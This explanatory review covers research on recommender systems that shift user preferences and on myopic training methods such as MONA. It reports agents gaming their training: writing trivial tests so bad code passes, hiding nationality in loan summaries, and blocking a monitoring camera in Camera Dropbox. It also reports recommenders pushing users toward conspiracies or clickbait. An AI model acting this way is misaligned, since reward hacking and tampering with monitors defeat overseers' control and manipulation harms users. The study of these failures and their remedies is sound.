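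The agents in the unit test kept exploring at a constant rate, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. But the theorem still supports the view that the cooperating agents were switching back and forth, not following a fixed policy of cooperating. Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never converge to any policy.

In the terminology of Krueger and colleagues, Q-learning reveals the incentive, because the agent cooperates more often than chance would produce. Yet its training never credits cooperation with the reward it brings one step later. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a paper on pricing algorithms, distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which firms sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing one another, from "spurious" collusion, in which their algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would pay. The Q-learner's cooperation is closer to the spurious kind.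 The agent gains by changing its future state, but it does so because it misjudges the value of defecting.

This makes the failure sensitive to details of the algorithm. *Learning to Charge More* cites a finding by Dolgopolov that, under a different exploration rule, memoryless Q-learners keep cooperating as exploration vanishes only if they learn fast enough. How exploration changes over time also matters. Many simulations of pricing algorithms let it fade out, but in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) argue that real systems will probably keep exploring so they can adapt. They find that Q-learners with a constant exploration rate can still spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. But these learners remember the previous round and value future rewards, so the result does not show that myopic learners would do the same.

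### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates improves the state for the learner that arrives next, and benefits only if it returns to that copy before the outer loop ranks the learners. If N is larger than the number of steps between rankings, it cannot return in time.

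Swapping withholds the reward for cooperating and also penalizes cooperation. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so a cooperator that improves a rival's score lowers its own rank. In the five-learner example, suppose every learner moves on after each step. A's defection now harms E, which arrives next, cooperates and gets −1. The outer loop replaces E with a defector, which then harms D. By step 7 all five learners are defecting, as the designers want.

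In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of learners with no outer loop. With swapping, none of the Q-learners ever cooperated most of the time, because an agent's current action was then only weakly related to the state it found.

The exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, but in a small population the outer loop may soon fill neighboring environments with copies of the same learner. A cooperator would then often inherit its state from a copy of itself, which would partly restore the link between a learner's policy and its state.

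Context swapping also assumes the copies do not influence each other. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but the readers of a real news site talk to one another. The site would also need many separate audiences, similar enough that a recommender trained on one would work on the next.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests are deliberately simple, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which recommendations change the readers. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the click.

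The top article has two effects on users of the same type. Their loyalty to the site rises or falls in proportion to their interest in that type of article, which changes how often they visit and so produces covariate shift. Their interest in that type also goes up, whatever it was before, which produces concept shift. Both shifts are built into the experiment and happen with or without an outer loop, so it tests only whether an outer loop makes them faster or larger.

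Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, once with population-based training and once without, using the same random seeds. Each learner had its own copy of the site, and all copies started with the same users. The outer loop selected for accuracy every 10 steps.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and further. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically accounted for almost all visits.

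Greater drift alone doesn't show that the outer loop revealed an incentive. In this simulation, users become more loyal to a recommender as it gets better at showing them what they like, so better predictions can also speed up drift. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

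This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide. A learner that fails a unit test gives up some of its current score, but the simulated recommender can change its users without giving up any. Krueger and colleagues did not repeat their control experiments on the news site, so they cannot say whether the longer time scale, the correlation or something else increased the drift. The pattern held across a range of settings, as long as the types of user started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

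Context swapping did not help in this simulation, the experiment that most resembles a real recommender. It had no clear effect on the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site come to have different users as they drift apart, so a recommender that suits one copy can be wrong for the next. Other researchers later reran the simulation with a changed objective instead of context swapping.

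### Larger tests of myopic training

No published study appears to have repeated the population-based experiments on a larger scale. The prisoner's dilemma is difficult to use on a trained language model. The model might cooperate because of how the prompt describes the game, or because it imitates cooperative people in its training text, and neither would show that its training had revealed an incentive. Fine-tuning the model on the game, with a discount factor of 0, would be closer to the original test.

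Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on whether ordinary myopic training works in larger models. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", they trained agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks where the first step could make it easier to score well on the second. An agent trained with MONA gets credit for each action's immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, but not for what later happens.

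In one task, the agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge checked that the test cases were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test cases with the score the code later earned, so the agent learned to write correct but trivial test cases that bad code could pass. The myopic agent got the same rewards at each step, but its test cases got no credit for the code's score. Its measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

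In another task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's decisions became much less accurate, but the myopic agent's did not.

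In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both kinds of agent had tried the trick during training. The myopic agent still did not learn it, which is good evidence that the training hid the incentive.

These results match those of the plain learners in the unit tests, but they do not show what would happen if an outer loop selected agents by their total score. The tasks are short and artificial, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave training room to improve it.

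A further experiment on the loan task shows another way later consequences can re-enter myopic training. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of a decision model and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The agent being trained still got no credit for its own later actions, but it soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the tone and made more accurate decisions. A news site could make the same mistake by training a myopic recommender on today's click plus an estimate, based on past readers' behavior, of how many clicks the reader will make next month.

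## What can myopia not prevent, and what does it cost?

A recommender rewarded only for today's clicks has no incentive to change its users so that they click more tomorrow, but it may change them anyway. Each recommendation still affects the person who reads it, and some ways of changing people produce more clicks the same day. The drawback of myopia is that a system that ignores the future also can't plan for its users' benefit.

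### Drift that no reward pays for

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. Her interest may change each time the system shows her the item. They call her interest *weakly degenerate* if it is certain to move arbitrarily far from its starting value, and *strongly degenerate* if it also stays away.

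Weak degeneracy requires very little. Apart from a technical continuity condition, it is enough that each showing of an item has some chance of raising a user's interest when it is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. If the system keeps showing the item forever, a long enough run in one direction will eventually carry the user's interest past any limit. Strong degeneracy also requires that the change from each showing has a maximum size, and that interest far from the middle moves further out by at least some fixed amount per showing, on average.

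In a simple case, each showing of an item multiplies a user's interest in it by 1 + k. With k = 0.01, her interest doubles about every 70 showings. With k = −0.01, it halves about as often. k depends on the user, not on the recommender's objective. The recommender affects only how often she sees the item, and so how fast her interest changes.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that shows a user five out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. If her interest in an item is μ, she clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, which differs between items, and a missing click lowers it by δ. At an interest of 1 she clicks 73 percent of the time, so with δ = 0.01 her interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At −1 it falls by the same amount. (About half the items had a negative δ, which pulls her interest back toward zero instead.)

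One simulated recommender, the *oracle*, knows a user's interests exactly and always shows the five items she currently likes most. It maximizes immediate clicks and ignores later ones, yet her interests drifted quickly. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn her interests from clicks, caused slower drift. Even random recommendations caused some drift, though it was the slowest. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and her strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

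A further recommender, the *optimal oracle*, chose the items with the largest δ and produced by far the fastest drift. Jiang and colleagues describe it as maximizing long-term engagement, which is doubtful because it drove some interests down as well as up, and a user rarely clicks on items she has learned to dislike. Still, the comparison separates the drift caused by serving people what they like from the extra drift caused by selecting items to produce it.

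More accurate prediction did not help, since the oracle was already perfectly accurate. Adding a little noise to its choices sped up the drift by leading it to items with a larger δ, although adding more noise slowed the drift again. Continually adding new items works in principle, because the system then never has to show any one item forever. This is guaranteed to work only if the number of items grows at least in proportion to time. In runs of 10,000 steps, slower growth was enough to stop the drift with random recommendation and one bandit algorithm, while the other bandit algorithm needed proportional growth. Both oracles kept causing drift at every growth rate.

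All of this depends on users' interests reinforcing themselves, which Jiang and colleagues assumed. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) extends such models to users whose interests also shift at random. Neither paper establishes how common self-reinforcing interests are among real people.

Users' behavior can also narrow while their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, every user picks one item she has not had before, weighing how good it looks against its place in the list. She chooses the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as good. The system then treats her choice as evidence of her taste, although the ranking partly caused that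 choice.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this with the similarity under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true preferences. When the systems trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When the systems retrained at every step, users became more and more alike without getting correspondingly more out of their choices. This happened with all four ordinary algorithms tested, including recommendation by popularity and by the choices of friends. Users who got less out of the system had generally become the most like their nearest neighbor. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the same comparison.

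The systems in this simulation had no long-term objective, so making them myopic would have changed nothing. The problem was mistaken inference. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the recorded choices differently made users less alike and served them better.

### A person whose rewards change

Both simulations specify what the recommender earns when a user clicks, but it is less clear what counts as good service once the recommender has changed what she likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects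 how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. His judgment of each action depends on his state at the time:

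| | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A recommender trained on clicks gets a reward at each step that depends on what Bob is like at that step. If it always shows conspiracies, it gets −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps, compared with 10H for doing nothing.

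| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore benefits the recommender when the horizon is longer than two steps. If the recommender instead has an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, influencing Bob from the start is better for it than leaving him alone when γ is above 0.55.

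A one-step horizon removes the recommender's incentive to convert Bob from his natural state, but not its incentive to keep him converted. If a friend converts him, even a myopic recommender will keep showing him conspiracies, because that now scores 100 and stopping scores −100.

The model can show when influence increases reward, but the numbers alone cannot show whether the influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues argue that to conclude from the numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, one must assume that rewards can be added up over time and that the judgments of his two selves can be put on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The same paper gives an example with exactly the same numbers in which the influence looks much better. An AI trainer nudges Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but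 once she has more energy, she wants the nudges to continue.

### Why no horizon is safe in general

Krueger and colleagues recommended myopia as protection against unwanted influence. But other researchers have found cases where a one-step horizon encourages influence or a longer one discourages it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent trained on five-step episodes cannot carry out a ten-step plan, so it cannot learn that the plan works. A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the initial losses, as they do with Bob. But it can also make the agent count later harms, so that some influence no longer brings a net gain.

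They prove a general result about the second effect. It applies when the following conditions hold:

- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- There are finitely many states, and every action has a certain result.
- One action, in a state the system can reach, switches the person to the second reward function, and nothing switches her back.
- In the long run, some way of serving the changed person earns a higher average reward per step than any way of serving the unchanged person.

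With a long enough horizon, every optimal policy then influences her, because the system takes the loss from the switch once and collects the gain at every later step. If the switch loses C and the gain is g per step, influence produces a net gain when the horizon is longer than C/g. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who returns to normal when the recommender stops, but the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 200/90, or about 2.2 steps.

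The theorem depends most on its last condition. If changed users are less rewarding to serve, the theorem does not apply, and a long horizon may give the system an incentive to avoid changing users. The theorem is also about optimal policies, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that a particular training method would reveal it.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly than Krueger and colleagues do. They compare how a person's reward function would develop under the system with how it would develop if the system did nothing. In their definition, the system has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes that development, even by accident. For example, a system rewarded only for acting randomly would have one if random actions happened to change people. The oracle in the earlier simulation would have one too, although it gained nothing from the drift.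 Carroll and colleagues chose the broad definition because side effects can be harmful, but it does not separate whether a system changes people from whether it gains by doing so.

Clickbait is an example of influence that brings an immediate reward. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site gives an ordinary story 1 point on average and a clickbait story 1.5. After one clickbait story, she loses that trust and gives every later story 0.6. A myopic recommender shows her clickbait on the first visit and earns 6.9 points over ten visits, whereas ordinary stories would have earned 10. A recommender that plans for all ten visits waits until the last one to show clickbait, when losing her trust can no longer lower its score on later visits. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

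Influencing people can also increase a system's reward immediately if they rate its output after the influence has taken effect. If Bob rates the first conspiracy video only after it has converted him, the video scores 100 instead of −100, so even a system with a one-step horizon gets more reward for converting him.

As the horizon grows, a given kind of influence may go from impossible to possible but not worthwhile for the system, and then to worthwhile. Clickbait, by contrast, is worthwhile over short horizons and stops being so over longer ones. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case where influence switches between worthwhile and not worthwhile any number of times as the horizon grows. They conclude that choosing a horizon cannot solve the problem by itself. Myopia is one of eight objectives they compare, all of which are flawed.

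### Foresight from an overseer

A designer who shortens the horizon to protect Bob may therefore end up with more clickbait. MONA, the method from Google DeepMind that kept agents from writing trivial tests and hiding nationality in loan summaries, tries to avoid this trade-off by getting its foresight from an overseer. At each step the agent maximizes

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. On the news site, rᴵ could be today's click and rᴬ an editor's mark. If the editor expects clickbait to cost the site its readers' trust and marks it −0.8, a clickbait story earns 0.7 and an ordinary story with a mark of 0 earns 1. The recommender then avoids clickbait, even though training never credits it with a later visit.

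Approval can teach a recommender different things than a long horizon can. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to show people opposing posts because doing so led to later clicks, which it was rewarded for. An editor who didn't know about this effect would have no reason to rate those posts highly, since the reader was unlikely to enjoy them. MONA would not pass the reward for later clicks back to the earlier posts, so the recommender would not learn the strategy, even if the editor never recognized it. But if the editor can see why a series on housing would be worth a reader's time, the recommender can learn to show it without being rewarded for what happens afterward.

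Farquhar and colleagues tested this over longer sequences in a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers intend the agent to deliver one box, but it can earn a second point by blocking the camera's view before delivering both boxes. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box, as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera.

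They also added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, and a longer horizon made tampering more likely. Even with a lot of noise, however, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well and did not tamper.

### How the overseer can bring the problem back

Like other myopic agents, an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence what matters only for later rewards, such as how easy the overseer will be to please next week. But it can have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to show that the agent can have an instrumental control incentive over the immediate result of its action, its immediate reward and its current approval. It may therefore gain by making an action look more useful than it is.

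The choice of overseer matters a great deal. An editor who judges recommendations for Bob can remain unmoved by conspiracy theories. But if Bob himself gives the approval after watching the video, the system gets immediate credit for changing his mind. MONA does not protect against this, because a single persuasive action can earn both the reward and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues say the same of chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. In their programming task, an agent could also cheat in one step by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests.

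The source of the overseer's foresight also matters. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the overseer to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is restrictive, so they usually prefer that the overseer judge how useful the action would be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. The more approval depends on actual outcomes, the more the training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. It is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning if the overseer plays out every action in the real world and approves whichever scored best.

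An overseer who never sees an outcome can still approve the wrong thing if approval depends on an accurate prediction of the score. In the loan task, a prediction market might detect the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward. Likewise, the highest-scoring plan in Camera Dropbox is to block the camera, so a perfect forecast of the score would favor tampering. The experiment instead based approval on the value of a plan that behaved as intended. Approval has to reflect what the overseer wants to happen, which is harder to specify than a score.

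MONA also does not guarantee what the agent will do. An agent might happen to carry out the first half of a harmful plan because it looks good in the short term, or it might have acquired a tendency to pursue such plans from something other than MONA's reward.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually score lower than one trained on the full horizon, because it does not optimize the total score. This can be an advantage when the score is wrong, as in the programming task, but it is a loss when the score is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have rated it poorly, and the program would have had little chance of learning it.

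The loss depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy. If approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent can therefore surpass the person it learns from. But both results assume exact optimization and exact approval values, and a human overseer could not supply such values for a complicated task.

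Designers also have to decide how much an agent may do in one step. A long step may contain a whole harmful plan, while shorter steps require the overseer to supply more of the foresight. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most bad behavior. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

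Most practical overseers would be trained models, since people cannot judge every action. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted tampering, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares the best run with the original experiment's published data for agents based on neural networks:

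| Training | Tampered with the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned approval, the agent did not tamper, but it also failed most of the time at its task of pushing a box into a hole, so it may not have been capable of tampering. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that longer training might restore the intended behavior or bring the tampering back. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a learned overseer can be both useful and safe. Heath suggests testing the method on recommenders next, and expects the main difficulty to be finding an approval signal that captures what users value and not just what keeps them engaged.

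## Can preference shifts be estimated and penalized before deployment?

Shortening a recommender's horizon limits what it can plan, but doesn't show how it will affect users. Designers can instead predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, compare that with a change they trust, and penalize the recommender for the difference. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and tested it on simulated users.

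*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that researchers can either take a model of changing preferences from existing theory or learn one from data. The designers of the simulations in earlier sections took the first approach, specifying exactly how each recommendation changes a user. Carroll and colleagues use data to learn how preferences change, and make assumptions only about how people choose.

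### Inferring preferences from choices

A list of numbers u stands for a user's current preferences, and another list x describes an item. The user's engagement with the item is u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, or selection of items, and the user picks one. The logs record slates and choices but never u, so the method needs a rule that connects them:

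P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u·x)

This is a version of the *logit* rule, which economists often use to model choice. β sets how consistently the user picks what she likes. Suppose a reader's engagement is 0.8 with sport and 0.2 with politics, and half the slate is sport. She picks sport 65 percent of the time with β = 1 and 92 percent of the time with β = 4. If sport fills three quarters of the slate and β = 1, she picks it 85 percent of the time, although her preferences are the same. The rule therefore lets the method discount choices that mostly reflect what was on offer.

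A neural network then reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule turns this into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate:

P(x | next slate, history) = Σ P(x | next slate, u) × P(u | history)

where the sum runs over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the choices that users actually made. The network never sees anyone's true preferences, but it can predict choices through this rule only by producing preferences that would explain them.

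### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the method starts with a real user's history and uses the new recommender to generate a slate. It draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives an estimate of the user's preferences at each future step.

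This procedure starts from users as they are now, but the current recommender may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer from a user's later choices what she preferred when she first arrived. A third network starts from that estimate and simulates how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender, so that the penalty can compare a user's preferences with those she would have had otherwise.

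All of this requires the networks to predict responses to slates that the old recommender may rarely have shown. If a news site has never shown its sports fans a page of opera reviews, its logs contain little evidence of how such a page would affect them. According to the paper, real logs will probably cover many different recommenders, which would help.

### Measuring a shift against a safe one

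Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad shift. They name some *safe shifts*, courses of preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any recommender whose users end up far from them. They propose two:

- **Initial preferences.** The user keeps the preferences she arrived with. The authors call this baseline very crude.
- **Natural preference shifts.** The user's preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random. Ideally, the baseline would be how she would develop if she could see and consider everything available, but no data on such a person exist.

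The distance between the induced shift and a safe one is

D = Σ E[u_induced·x − u_safe·x]

where x is the item that the user picks at each step under the new recommender. The distance is large if she enjoys what she is reading but would not have enjoyed it with her safe preferences.

The simplest penalized objective would be engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Engagement under the induced preferences appears in all three terms, so they combine into

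(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × u_induced·x + ν₁ × u_initial·x + ν₂ × u_natural·x

With ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3, the penalized recommender gives equal weight to how much the user would like an item as she is, as she was, and as she would have been with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues use these weights in their experiments and describe the combination as a way of hedging their bets about the value of a preference shift.

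Despite its name, D measures how much better the items a user reads suit her current preferences than her initial ones, not how far her preferences have moved. Suppose that preferences and items are points on a circle, that engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, and that a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°. If she reads an item at 270°, her engagement is 1, but it would have been −0.77 with her initial preferences, so the step adds 1.77 to D. If she reads an item at 200°, halfway between the two, her engagement is the same with either set of preferences, so the step adds nothing. D can be negative if the items suit her initial preferences better than her current ones.

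### A simulation where moving users pays

In the experiments, users start near 130° on this circle, with a standard deviation of 20°, and the available content is spread evenly around it. The consistency of users' choices, β, depends on their position. It has one peak at 80°, where β = 1, and a higher one at 270°, where β = 4. Under the choice rule, a user shown an even mix of content has an average engagement of about 0.45 per step at the first peak and 0.86 at the second. A recommender that maximizes engagement can therefore gain by moving users to 270°, where their choices are more predictable.

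The rules for how preferences change come from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences. Simulated users tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect the most common items in the current slate to become even more common. For example, a user who sees 60 percent sport and 40 percent politics expects about 77 percent sport in the future. A recommender can thus change users' preferences by changing what they expect to see.

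Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders directly on these simulated users and scored them using the users' true preferences. The long-horizon versions had a discount factor of 0.99. Each figure is a total over an episode, averaged over 1,000 episodes (the sums differ slightly from the parts because of rounding):

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement under initial preferences | Engagement under natural preferences | Sum |
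|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and concentrated users' preferences in one region, far from where they began. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but much less. Random slates let preferences drift toward the other peak. The long-horizon recommender does so badly on the two safe-shift measures because its users were reading things they would, on average, have disliked with either their original or their natural preferences.

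With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both baselines. The paper describes the loss in engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the unpenalized myopic recommender achieved. A loss of that size would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

The penalized recommenders were also trained to maximize this sum, so it is not an independent test of the penalty. A high score shows that the training worked, but whether the resulting shifts are better depends on whether the baselines are good. The paper's plots of users' preferences are more direct evidence, since they show where those preferences ended up.

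By the formula above, the distance between the induced and initial preferences under the penalized long-horizon recommender is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. The negative value means that users were picking items that suited their initial preferences better than their induced ones. This is a strange result for a method meant to serve users, and it occurs because two of the three sets of preferences the method counts are ones that users no longer have or never had.

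The penalized myopic recommender got more engagement than the unpenalized one, although engagement counted for less in its objective. This is possible because myopic training does not maximize total engagement. The paper describes the penalized recommender's behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

### When the user model comes from data

A real company cannot look up its users' true preferences, and it would not want to train an untested recommender on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a user model learned from 10,000 logged trajectories of 10 steps each, using 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. They trained new long-horizon recommenders on this model. They then scored all the long-horizon recommenders twice, once with the true preferences and once with the model's estimates:

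| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalized, trained on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender was trained only on the learned model, with a true sum of 15.52 instead of 16.05. The estimates also put both penalized recommenders well above both unpenalized ones. According to the paper, the estimates preserve the ranking. This holds for the penalized and unpenalized versions of each method, but the two penalized recommenders change places.

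The estimates were least accurate for the most harmful recommender. The unpenalized recommender trained on the model had a true sum of 3.36, less than half its estimated 7.17. Its engagement under natural preferences was −1.83, but the model estimated it at +1.48. An engineer who saw only the estimates would correctly prefer the penalized version, but would think the unpenalized one served users tolerably well.

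The logs in this experiment were also unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80 percent of the time, whereas the random baseline always does. The other half came from slates chosen at random, each concentrated on one kind of content. The logs were meant to represent a company that has already deployed something close to its safe baseline. A company whose logs all come from recommenders optimized for engagement would have to extrapolate much further.

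Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. The results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce preference shifts that increase the recommender's reward, but not how often such shifts would increase reward in practice.

### What choices cannot reveal

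If a reader shown an even slate of sport and politics picks sport 65 percent of the time in January and 77 percent in June, her liking for sport relative to politics may have doubled. Or her liking may be the same and she may have become twice as consistent, with β rising from 1 to 2. Her choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. This is a particular problem here because consistency and preference change together in the simulation.

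The paper argues that some such assumption is almost unavoidable. Standard methods for learning hidden states and choice rules together require knowing how many numbers describe a user's internal state, and they assume that this state changes linearly. Earlier work on preference shifts made the much stronger assumption that the whole process of change was known. The method could avoid the choice rule by predicting only behavior and penalizing changes in it, but it would then no longer separate what people like from what they happened to see.

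They also tested a mistaken rule, with the wrong values of β around the circle. Moderate errors had little effect on the estimated preferences, but larger errors made the estimates less accurate. The mistaken rule also predicted choices less well, so they suggest that engineers could try several rules and keep the one that best predicts choices on new data.

Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, give reason to doubt that this check is sensitive enough. They compare two rules that both give one item an 88.1 percent chance of being chosen over another. When a third item is added, the least-liked item has a 9.0 percent chance of being chosen under one rule and 5.3 percent under the other. Someone who uses the wrong rule will therefore misjudge how much people dislike the items they don't choose.

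In simulations, 500 users each made up to 500 choices from menus of four items. In one test, the users followed the second rule. When the model assumed the logit rule instead, its loss on new choices rose only from 1.056 to 1.062, but a measure of error in the inferred preferences, based on what each user would choose from a whole catalog, rose from 0.345 to 1.491. The logit model still ranked items almost perfectly, but its estimates of how strongly users preferred one item to another were wrong. That would matter for the safe-shift metrics, which add up amounts of engagement.

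Their own method learns the choice rule and the preferences together. It matched the best loss in this test without being given the rule, and had a preference error of 0.459. But it assumes that the randomness in choices has the same distribution for every user and item, which would be false for Carroll and colleagues' simulated users. It also doesn't model how preferences change, so it could replace only part of the 2022 method.

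### Trying it on real people

Nobody appears to have applied the full method to real users. Even finding suitable data is difficult. Many recommender studies use MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings, but *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) explains that people usually enter all their ratings within a short time. These ratings reflect tastes they formed earlier, so the data don't show preferences changing over time.

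The closest study with real data comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a logit choice model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. The model uses a neural network to estimate each user's current tastes from their viewing history, and it treats a title as more attractive when it appears prominently on the homepage. In simulations of other recommenders, replacing the current one with random recommendations reduced engagement (the chance that a user watches something on a given day) by 16 percent.

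They checked the model against an experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. When one title loses viewers, the model should predict which others gain them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results. This supports one part of Carroll and colleagues' proposal, that a model learned from logs can predict how people will behave when the recommendations change.

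Predicting a change in preferences is harder. Someone who watches one baking show and then three more may have acquired the taste from the first, or may have had it all along. Zielnicki and colleagues call separating these two explanations the central challenge in their field, but say they were more interested in modeling how preferences evolve. They measured engagement and the variety of what people watched, not how far Netflix had changed anyone's tastes. In the causal diagram of *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024), a rating likewise depends on both the user's true initial preference and her history with the system, so an estimate of induced shift has to separate the two.

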